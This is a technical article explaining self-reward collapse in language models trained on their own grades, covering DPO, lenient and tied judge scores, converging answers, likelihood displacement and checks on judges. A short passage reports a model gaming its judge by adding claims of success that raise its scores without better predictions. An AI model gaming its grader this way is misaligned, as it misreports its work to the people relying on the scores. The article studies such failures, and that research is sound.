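# Self-reward collapse in language models that judge their own training data, and the remedies for it

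## How a model is trained on its own grades

A self-rewarding loop trains a language model in rounds on preferences that the model produces itself. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them. A training step then makes answers like the high-graded ones more likely and answers like the low-graded ones less likely, and the resulting model writes and grades the answers for the next round. The method needs little human labelling, which is slow and expensive. A model that learns only from human grades may also get no better than the people who give them, a limit the method's inventors hoped to remove.

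Self-reward collapse occurs when a model trained on its own grades has nothing left to learn from them. The model gives nearly every answer a good grade, or writes answers so alike that no grade could separate them, and further rounds of training then have no effect or make the model worse. How this happens depends on what the model learns from in each round, so this section starts with the training method.

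### Learning from pairs

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. This probability distribution over answers is called the model's policy, and the model itself is often called a policy too. The usual first step in turning a raw language model into an assistant is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, typically written by people, and adjust the model to make each of those answers more probable. The training data includes no examples of answers to avoid.

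A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels can come from people or from a judge, which is a language model that receives the prompt, an answer and a marking scheme and returns a grade. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge and the policy (the model being trained) are the same network given different prompts.

The older way of learning from pairs has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ that scores answers in line with the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both stages, and most self-rewarding loops build on their method, DPO. The derivation is short. The policy that best trades off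 reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed copy, the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, far too expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, in which the troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy, the reference model and the labels:

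$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how much more probable an answer is under $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training, than under the reference model. The subscripts mark the winning (chosen) and losing (rejected) answers. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs.

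The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the margin starts at zero and the loss at about 0.69. Training increases the margin. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls from one half at the start to about 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, so pairs with a large margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

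DPO has no explicit penalty term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty still acts through the reference model. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from that model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probabilities of the two answers have to move apart by 20, relative to the reference model, before the margin reaches 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, they have to move apart by only 4. Rafailov and colleagues limit how far the policy moves because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and because an unconstrained policy tends to settle on a single high-reward answer. Both reasons apply fairly strongly when the policy writes its own training data.

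This loss includes the label but not the judge's grades, so a pair graded 5 against 1 starts with the same loss and weight as a pair graded 4.33 against 4.

### Three different margins

People who run these loops speak of "the margin" and can mean any of three quantities. An invented example keeps them apart.

A user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A is long and nicely laid out, but it recommends twelve minutes, which gives a hard yolk. Answer B is one line and recommends six minutes. The judge grades each answer three times on a five-point scale. Answer A gets 4, 4 and 5, and Answer B gets 4, 4 and 3. A has the higher average, 4.33 to 3.67, so it becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one. The score margin, which is the chosen answer's average minus the rejected answer's, is 0.67.

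A cook now marks the same two answers on the same scale and gives A a 2 and B a 4. The quality gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, as measured by something outside the loop. Here it is 2 − 4 = −2, so the label is wrong.

DPO has no access to the cook. Suppose that training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of B by 10. The implicit reward margin rises from 0 to 1.5, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.20. In the next round, the policy writes two long, well-formatted answers that both recommend twelve minutes, and the judge gives each 4.33.

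| | Before training | After training on the pair | New answers, next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score margin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Quality gap | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Implicit reward margin | 0 | 1.5 | no pair to train on |

The training log for the first round looks excellent, even though the model now gives worse advice. The implicit reward margin measures how well the policy has learned the labels, whether or not they were right. It can be positive even when the chosen answer has become less likely. If the log-probability of A had fallen by 5 and that of B by 20, the margin would still be 1.5. The score margin comes from the judge, so it reflects the judge's errors. Only the quality gap requires an outside measurement, so it takes the most effort to obtain and is the most likely to be missing from a report. From here on, margin collapse means that the score margin or the quality gap shrinks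 towards zero over successive rounds, which can happen even while the implicit reward margin rises within each round.

### The recipe of January 2024

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the version of the loop that later work mostly starts from. Earlier schemes also ran DPO in rounds, but with a separate, frozen reward model. The group, at Meta and New York University, wanted a judge that improves along with the policy, so they used one model as both.

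They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023, and two small sets of seed data. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote answers and ranked them. The first set paired 3,200 prompts with the answers people had ranked highest. The second set was for teaching the model to judge answers. Open Assistant has rankings but no written assessments, so they fine-tuned a model on the first set and had it grade the human answers, giving each a short justification and a score out of five. They kept an assessment only where the order of the scores agreed with the human ranking, which left 1,630 training examples.

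Even at this stage, many of the grades were 4s, so the group threw out some examples with the most common score to keep the set from being too lopsided.

The marking scheme is additive. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for being useful, a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an assistant would write it, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing extraneous. The scheme's wording greatly affected how well the grades matched human judgments. With the same model as judge, this scheme agreed with the human ranking on 65.1% of answer pairs, while a scheme that described each of the five grades as a separate category agreed on 26.6% and had a slightly negative rank correlation with human rankings.

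Supervised fine-tuning on both seed sets gave the first model, M1. Each further round then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts in the style of the seed prompts, and filters removed near-duplicates and unsuitable ones.
2. The current model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, sampled with some randomness so that they would differ.
3. The same model graded each candidate three times, because its grades varied from one attempt to the next, and the group averaged the three.
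4. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. If the two scores were equal, the group discarded the pair.
5. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ trained the current model on the pairs and so produced the next one.

M2 was trained on 3,964 preference pairs built from M1's grades, and M3 on 6,942 pairs built from M2's. Only two of the three "iterations" in the results therefore involve training on self-produced preferences. The first, which produced M1, is ordinary fine-tuning.

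The score margin only affects which pairs are created in step 4, because the loss ignores grades. With whole-number grades and three samples per answer, the smallest margin that can produce a pair is a third of a point, which can result from a single differing grade out of six. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of four candidates makes the average margin wider than for two random answers, but the recipe sets no larger minimum.

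Human judgement enters this process only through the seed data, and the DPO rounds after M1 use no human data. However, the group did use an outside judge to decide when to stop training in each round. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare its answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. Anyone who copies the recipe without this step removes an outside check that was present in every round.

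### What the first loop achieved

Llama 2 and the models it competed with are long out of date, but the results were striking at the time. M3 had a win rate of 20.44% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 2 had a win rate of 17.19%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.76%.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
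| Self-graded pairs in its DPO round | none | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench, multi-turn questions (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's pairwise agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

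In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, again judged by GPT-4, M2 also beat M1, winning 55.5% and losing 11.7%, and M3 beat M2, winning 47.7% and losing 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues judged another 50 prompts themselves in a blind comparison and also found a growing advantage over a model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The second self-graded round therefore still improved general answer quality on every measure they tried.

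The table shows that answers more than doubled in length over two rounds, although the fifth point of the marking scheme is supposed to go to answers with nothing superfluous. Language models used as graders are known to favour longer answers, and a language model graded at every stage here: the policy itself during training, Claude 2 at the checkpoints, and GPT-4 in the final comparison. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for part of the gain, but they report no win rates corrected for it. The human comparison offers some reassurance, but it is small, and people can also mistake length for thoroughness.

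The last two rows cover standard benchmarks, on which "Self-Rewarding Language Models" concludes that the model kept its abilities. The paper cautions that several of these tests score ready-made completions, which is a different task from the one DPO trains. That caveat fits the multiple-choice tests better than GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to produce an answer that matches the correct one. Scores on those two also fell in both rounds. The declines are only a few points, and M3 still did better on GSM8K than the model fine-tuned on the 3,200 human answers alone, which scored 50.72. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not move. Still, a small, steady loss on checkable questions alongside a large gain in a grader's ratings is a pattern to watch for in any loop of this kind.

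The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% before any training on judging examples to 78.7% after it, and then by another 3 points over the two self-rewarding rounds. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data that people had filtered. The later rounds contained no judging examples, and Yuan and colleagues suppose that the judge still improved because a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. Other measures were less clear. The share of answers graded a perfect 5 that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. All these figures describe how well the judge grades answers that people wrote. The loop depends on how well it grades the model's own latest answers, which are different and probably harder to judge, and the group did not measure that.

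A side experiment shows how much the method relies on contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. The group dropped the rejected answers and added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the supervised fine-tuning data. The resulting model beat the baseline on 29% of prompts and lost on 30%, so training on the top-scored answers alone brought no measurable improvement.

The other experiment ran the whole loop without the 1,630 judging examples. The model often failed to give a score in the right format, and the valid scores typically converged to 4. From the same number of prompts as before, the first round yielded 541 usable pairs, about a seventh of what the full recipe had produced, and the second yielded 429, about a sixteenth. Malformed scores and ties both contributed to the loss, but the paper does not report how much each did. The models still improved on the baseline but fell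 far behind those trained with the full recipe, and the gap grew in the second round. The paper that introduced the method thus also contains a small-scale case of margin collapse, which a modest amount of data based on human rankings held off in the main experiment.

Yuan and colleagues expected the loop's effect to saturate in realistic settings and called their results preliminary. They listed as open questions how further iterations would behave and whether the policy could learn to exploit its own judge, neither of which can be answered from two rounds on one model.

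### Self-grading at developers in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since used self-grading mainly as one reward among several, for tasks on which no program can check the answer. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, ranked its own open-ended answers in pairs against written rubrics, while Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that do have checkable answers. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot extended this in the next version to generative reward models, which are language models prompted to evaluate an answer, across chat, coding and search agents. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't gain by learning to satisfy just one, and keeps rule-based rewards for whatever rules can check. The report doesn't specify whether the grader shares its weights with the policy. In DeepSeek's V4 models, released on April 24, 2026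 (DeepSeek, 2026), the network that writes the answers also grades them on hard-to-verify tasks. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, reinforcement learning trains the network's judging directly, with rubrics and a small set of human annotations. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no measurement of the judge to support this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, defines self-reward as improvement from the policy's own feedback "without relying on additional rules or external models", and by that definition neither company runs a pure self-rewarding loop. Both companies also use reinforcement learning on fresh answers, whereas Yuan and colleagues used rounds of DPO, so findings about DPO loops apply only partly to these systems.

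## How lenient grading and similar answers use up the training signal

A lenient judge is not in itself a problem for a self-rewarding loop. If the judge adds one point to every score, the best and worst of four candidates stay the same, so they form the same preference pair, with the same labels and score margin. DPO does not use the scores, so the training step is also unchanged.

Lenient grading does harm when it raises some scores more than others, which is hard to avoid on a scale with a maximum. Suppose two answers deserve a 3 and a 5 out of five. A judge that is one point too generous gives the first a 4 but can't give the second more than a 5, so the margin falls from 2 to 1. A judge that is two points too generous gives both a 5, which leaves no preference to train on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a catalogue of evaluation failures in self-improving agents, reports an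 error of that size, in which a model gave a codebase 4 out of 5 and a human expert gave it 2. The paper argues that leniency is worse than noise because it is an error in a consistent direction, which an optimiser can exploit. In a loop that learns from rankings, this applies only to uneven leniency, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

Some weak answers also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how an agent's environment will respond, with a judge scoring its predictions. The model learned to add remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. Familiarity may also raise scores. In cases where a judge's preference for its own answers was harmful, *Mitigating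 Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between that preference and the judge's recognition of the answers as its own. The model writes every candidate in a self-rewarding loop, so an equal bonus for authorship would cancel out. If the bonus instead grew with how recognisable an answer is, it would favour the model's most typical answers over its best ones.

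How leniently a judge grades can depend on small details of the prompt. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had several judges grade the same 1,920 programs, whose unit-test results were known, under a strict and a lenient instruction. A one-word change moved the Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. On competition mathematics, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true rate of correct answers by 14 percentage points under the strict instruction and by 29 under the lenient one. These judges could only accept or reject an answer, so a judge that accepted wrong answers had no higher grade to give the right ones.

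### Ties at the top of the scale

A simple case shows what a ceiling costs. Suppose that a judge gives each candidate a 5 with probability $p$ and otherwise a 4, independently of the other candidates. All four candidates get a 5 with probability $p^4$, and all four get a 4 with probability $(1-p)^4$. The prompt therefore yields no preference pair with probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^4 + (1-p)^4$$

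The same reasoning works for seven candidates, a number that some later loops use.

| Probability of a 5 | Average score | All four candidates tie | All seven candidates tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 24.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 65.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 96.1% | 93.2% |

If the average score rises from 4.5 to 4.9, the share of usable prompts falls from 87.5% to 34.4% with four candidates. Sampling more candidates helps, but less as $p$ approaches 1.

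Real tie rates are probably higher than this for the same average score, because some prompts are easier than others. In the extreme case, a judge gives every answer to an easy prompt a 5 and every answer to a hard prompt a 4. The average can then be 4.5 even though no prompt yields a pair. Scores that bunch at any value below the top of the scale also produce ties. In the run that Yuan and colleagues did without judging examples, scores bunched at 4.

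Training logs can hide the problem. In this example, every surviving pair has a score margin of 1, so the average margin in the training data stays at 1 while the number of pairs falls. If ties count as zero, the average margin over all prompts drops from 0.875 to 0.344. Readers of a report on such a run therefore need the share of prompts that tied as well as the margin. The surviving pairs are also a skewed sample, because they come only from prompts on which at least one answer still earned a 4. The model keeps learning to avoid answers that would score 4, but learns nothing about which of two answers scoring 5 is better.

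### Breaking ties with repeated grades

The usual response to ties is to grade each candidate several times and average the results. Yuan and colleagues used three grades per answer, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used eleven. Averaging recovers information that single grades miss. If one answer gets a 5 in 90% of gradings and another in 70%, and each gets a 4 otherwise, single grades will often tie, but the averages over many grades settle near 4.9 and 4.7. That difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of its random error with eleven grades per answer, but only about 0.6 times with three.

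However, the averages can also differ between equally good answers. Suppose that four candidates are equally good and that each grading of any of them is a 5 with probability 0.9. All four tie in 65.6% of cases with one grade each, in 28.6% with the average of three grades, and in 3.3% with the average of eleven. Eleven grades per answer thus turn nearly every such prompt into a preference pair with a random label.

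Choosing the highest and lowest scores makes this noise look like a difference in quality. If the error in each score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest and lowest scores for four equally good answers will differ by about 1.03 points on average. For seven answers, the average difference is about 1.35 points.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the same problem with a judge that compared outputs directly. When two outputs were both plausible and differed only in surface form, the judge's preference became unstable and added noise to the training. One precaution is to require a minimum margin between scores. For helpfulness data, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping a prompt only if its best candidate scored above 6 and at least 2 points more than its worst. That should exclude many pairs whose ranking is close to random, but few pairs would pass if a lenient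 judge's scores bunched near the top.

### What happened to the scores in Meta-Rewarding

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a third role to the self-rewarding loop. Besides writing and grading answers, the model acted as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own gradings of the same answer and picking the better one. In the first two of four rounds, DPO trained the model on these choices as well as on the usual pairs of answers. The last two rounds used only pairs of answers. In every round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.

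To find out how the grading had changed, the group had successive versions of the judge score answers written by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. Since the model writing the answers hadn't changed, the rise reflects more lenient grading, not better answers. The meta-judge was the likely cause. It chose the grading with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second, so by the second round the judge was being trained largely to give higher scores.

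The judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole numbers. Wu and colleagues saw some benefit in this because it allowed finer distinctions between good answers. But the limitations they list include frequent ties on the five-point scale, scores so near the maximum that further improvement was hard to detect, and a drift towards high scores that made the judge worse at telling answers apart.

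The paper does not report tie rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. Wu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with GPT-4 on about 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, once counting each tie as half an agreement and once leaving ties out. The two results imply that the judge's averaged scores tied on about 17% of pairs before the first round, 10% after it, and 22% to 23% after each later round. In a comparison run without the meta-judge, the rate ended at about 5%. Ties were therefore more common when the judge was more generous, even though each score averaged eleven grades.

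On the pairs that didn't tie, the final judge trained with the meta-judge agreed with GPT-4 59.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the judge from the comparison run, which is barely better than chance. More ties therefore did not mean worse labels. A tie also does less harm than a wrong label, because it only removes a prompt from the loop, whereas DPO trains on the wrong label.

The model's answers also kept improving. Its win rate on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.5% before the first round to 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and 39.4%. In its last round, the comparison run went from 34.9% to 35.5%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, a change within the margin of error. That run came closer to stalling even though its judge produced far fewer ties, so bunched scores are evidently not the only thing that can slow a loop down.

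### Answers that grow alike

A loop can also run short of signal because the answers themselves have become too similar. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this affects training. Write $m$ for the implicit reward margin, $\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)$. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is fixed, so $m$ depends on the trainable parameters $\theta$ only through the policy's own log-probabilities. The chain rule then gives

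$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}$$

The weight is a single number. The direction is a vector with one entry per parameter. It gives the change in parameters that most increases the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's.

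A small implicit reward margin $m$ does not by itself stop DPO. The weight term in the gradient is at half its maximum when $m$ is zero and approaches zero only once the policy has learned the pair. If the gradient vanishes while $m$ is small, the direction term must have shrunk.

The direction shrinks when the two answers share text. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), and each term depends on the tokens before it. If two answers begin with the same 200 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly, and only the later terms contribute to the direction.

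In August 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, extended the argument to answers that differ in wording but have much the same meaning. They represent each answer by a vector $v$ of the network's internal activations and derive the bound

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|v_w - v_l\|$$

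The proof treats the gradient as a smooth function of $v$. By the mean value theorem, the function changes between two points by at most the distance between them times $C$, its highest rate of change along the way. If the two vectors converge, the direction goes to zero, and because the weight never exceeds $\beta$, the whole gradient does too.

The bound captures a real tendency but rests on strong assumptions. The proof assumes that text corresponds one-to-one with a continuous vector, although text is discrete. $C$ also differs from pair to pair, and the proof doesn't rule out that it grows as the distance shrinks. Two recipes that differ only in "six minutes" versus "twelve minutes" could have very similar vectors and still produce a clear gradient at that one word.

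A smaller gradient doesn't necessarily mean a smaller step. Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser or a variant of it, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every gradient in a round is ten times smaller, Adam still takes steps of about the same size. Progress in that round then depends mainly on how far the gradients from different pairs point in the same direction.

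Wang and colleagues also measured the narrowing over four rounds of an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B, with seven candidates per prompt. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers throughout, so that changes in the loop's own judge could not distort the scores. The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

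Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a loss of diversity after preference training and to rejected answers improving alongside the chosen ones, not to leniency. The improvement in rejected answers is partly a sign of success, since a working loop should make the model's worst answers better. But their data don't rule leniency out. The outside grader, GPT-4o-mini, used the same kind of additive five-point scheme as the loop's judge, so a ceiling in its scores could account for some of the narrowing. When Auto-J 13B, a separate grading model, replaced the model as judge, the loop reached a win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2 after four rounds, compared with 19.7% for self-grading. Wang and colleagues report no gap measurements for that run, so it is unclear whether the better judge also slowed the narrowing.

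They describe the outcome as a collapse of training, but their benchmark results for the same loop are milder than that.

| | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 5.96% | 6.3% | 4.81 |
| Round 1 | 10.99% | 6.7% | 5.33 |
| Round 2 | 15.71% | 7.7% | 5.60 |
| Round 3 | 17.08% | 9.4% | 5.74 |
| Round 4 | 19.69% | 8.8% | 5.66 |

The gains became smaller, and two of the three measures dipped slightly in the last round. Llama 3.1 70B improved on Arena-Hard in every round, from 26.2% after the first to 38.9% after the fourth. The ninefold narrowing on the 8B model therefore coincided with slower progress, and perhaps the start of a stall, but the loop had not halted after four rounds.

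For loops that use reinforcement learning instead of DPO, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training. The proof covers policy gradient methods, which push the policy towards answers in proportion to their reward. The reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers sampled from the policy. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power of −1/3. If all score differences shrink ninefold, the variance shrinks 81-fold and this minimum time rises about 4.3-fold, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. With DPO, a correct label based on a tiny difference counts as much as one based on a large difference, so much of the harm from small quality gaps comes from wrong labels becoming more common.

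### Both causes in one calculation

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, puts the two causes together. Suppose that a judge's score is the answer's true quality plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the errors for different answers are independent. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If the true gap between the answers is $\Delta$, the judge labels the pair correctly with probability

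$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A true gap of 1 gives a label accuracy of 92%. A gap of 1/9, the same proportional narrowing as on Llama 3.1 8B, gives 56%.

At the start of a DPO round, all pairs have the same weight. A correct label contributes the direction $d$ to the training step and a wrong label contributes $-d$, so the expected contribution is $a\,d - (1-a)\,d = (2a-1)\,d$. The factor $2a-1$ falls from 0.84 to 0.12, a loss of about 85%, and $d$ itself also shrinks as the answers grow more alike.

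Suppose the judge in the example is lenient and compresses scores near the top of the scale, so that a full point of real improvement raises its expected score by only half a point. The gap of 1/9 then shrinks to 1/18 in the judge's expected scores, and label accuracy drops to 53%.

| True gap | How the judge grades | Label accuracy | Expected first step (1 = all labels correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
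| 1 | one grade per answer | 92% | 0.84 |
| 1/9 | one grade per answer | 56% | 0.12 |
| 1/9 | one grade per answer, compressed scale | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1/9 | average of eleven grades | 70% | 0.40 |

Averaging looks much better here than it did for answers of equal quality, because these answers differ slightly in quality. The last row is optimistic because it assumes the eleven grades have independent errors. The row for the compressed scale may be too pessimistic, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 also has less random variation in its scores.

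More data can make up for noisy labels, but it takes a lot. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses DPO when each label has a probability $\varepsilon = 1-a$ of being flipped. For a corrected loss and a simplified class of policies, its bound on the error is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals $1/(2a-1)$, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. To keep the same bound when label accuracy drops from 92% to 56%, a developer would need about 45 times as many pairs, but a judge whose scores are near the ceiling supplies fewer pairs.

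Experiments with deliberately flipped labels confirm that wrong labels harm DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues found that its performance fell significantly at high noise levels. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested flip rates of up to 30% on a safety dataset, where every method got worse and plain DPO was highly sensitive. Both studies flipped labels at random, even on pairs where one answer was clearly better. A judge with random errors makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less, so these experiments probably overstate the harm from a given flip rate. Close pairs can still do some harm. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that gives no weight to pairs with a flip probability of one half, on the grounds that they could otherwise impair the model.

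### From a stall to degradation

Random error in the grades can lower label accuracy to 50% but no further. The expected training step can therefore shrink towards zero but not reverse, which stalls training. Bias can lower accuracy below 50%. Suppose the judge in the example also adds 0.3 points to the longer answer of each pair, and consider pairs in which the longer answer is worse. The judge still labels 84% of these pairs correctly when the true gap is 1, but only 39% when the gap is 1/9. At 39%, $2a-1$ is −0.21, so the average step on these pairs makes the worse answer more likely, even though the bias has not changed. Averaging eleven grades lowers the accuracy further, to 19%, because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

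Even unbiased label noise can damage the model. Right and wrong labels cancel on average, but never exactly over a few thousand pairs, and Adam can rescale the remaining gradient into steps of nearly normal size. The model then drifts in an arbitrary direction, which is more likely to harm a well-trained model than to help it. Because the judge shares the policy's parameters, the drift can also affect the grading.

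Similar answers can also cause harm when the labels are correct. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. After one small gradient step of size $\eta$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

For very different answers, the second term in the brackets is usually small and the chosen answer becomes more likely. If the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_l$ is sufficiently longer, the expression is negative and the chosen answer becomes less likely. The rejected answer's probability falls even further, so the implicit reward margin still grows and the loss still improves. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse. The effect vanishes only when the two gradients are the same, as in the bound from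 Wang and colleagues. Training can therefore be harmful on pairs of answers that are similar but not practically identical.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it can be severe. In their simplest experiments, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the training pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations largely prevented this drop.

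Displacement may also help explain why answers grow alike. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a very small model, on human preference data and tracked how its probabilities changed. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9, that of the rejected answers by 26.4 and that of unrelated answers by 27.6, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9. The gap between chosen and rejected answers widened by 14.5, so by that measure the training looked successful. In a self-rewarding loop, a model with its probability concentrated in this way writes the next round's candidates, which will tend to be more alike and harder to grade. The effect is probably weaker in most loops than in this experiment, which made five or six passes through the same data, whereas Wang and colleagues made one pass per round.

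Wang and colleagues did observe degradation, but in a different kind of loop. As a comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in each round only on the answers it had graded highest. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.7% to 9.6% after two rounds, then fell to 6.6% after four. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 6.3% at the start to 4.5% at the end, and its MT-Bench score fell from 4.81 to 4.48. Displacement can't explain this decline, because there were no rejected answers to push down. Errors in the model's own grades, a loss of diversity, or both could have caused it.

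Their DPO loops did not clearly reach that point within four rounds. The closest case was Llama 3.2 3B, which won about 23 of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons before the first round, 31 after it, and 22 after the third. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

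## How to test whether the judge can still be trusted

Some checks on a judge use only the grades that the loop already produces, while others need an outside grader or questions with known answers. The checks that use existing grades come first because they take less work and can show that a round has too little usable data to be worth training on, but they can't show whether the grades are right.

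| Check, in order | What it needs | Fault it reveals | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tied prompts | the loop's own grades | too few prompts yield a pair | wrong labels on the remaining pairs |
| Score distribution | the loop's own grades, plus a fixed set of old answers | bunched scores, growing leniency | errors that leave the distribution unchanged |
| Answer length and diversity | the answers | a judge that favours length, answers growing alike | short, varied answers that are wrong |
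| Quality gap | a fixed outside grader | labels that no longer follow quality | errors that the outside grader also makes |
| Discrimination | questions with known answers | acceptance of wrong answers | faults on open-ended tasks |

### Ties and scores

The share of prompts on which all candidates tie can be compared between rounds only if every round uses the same number of candidates and the same number of grades per answer.

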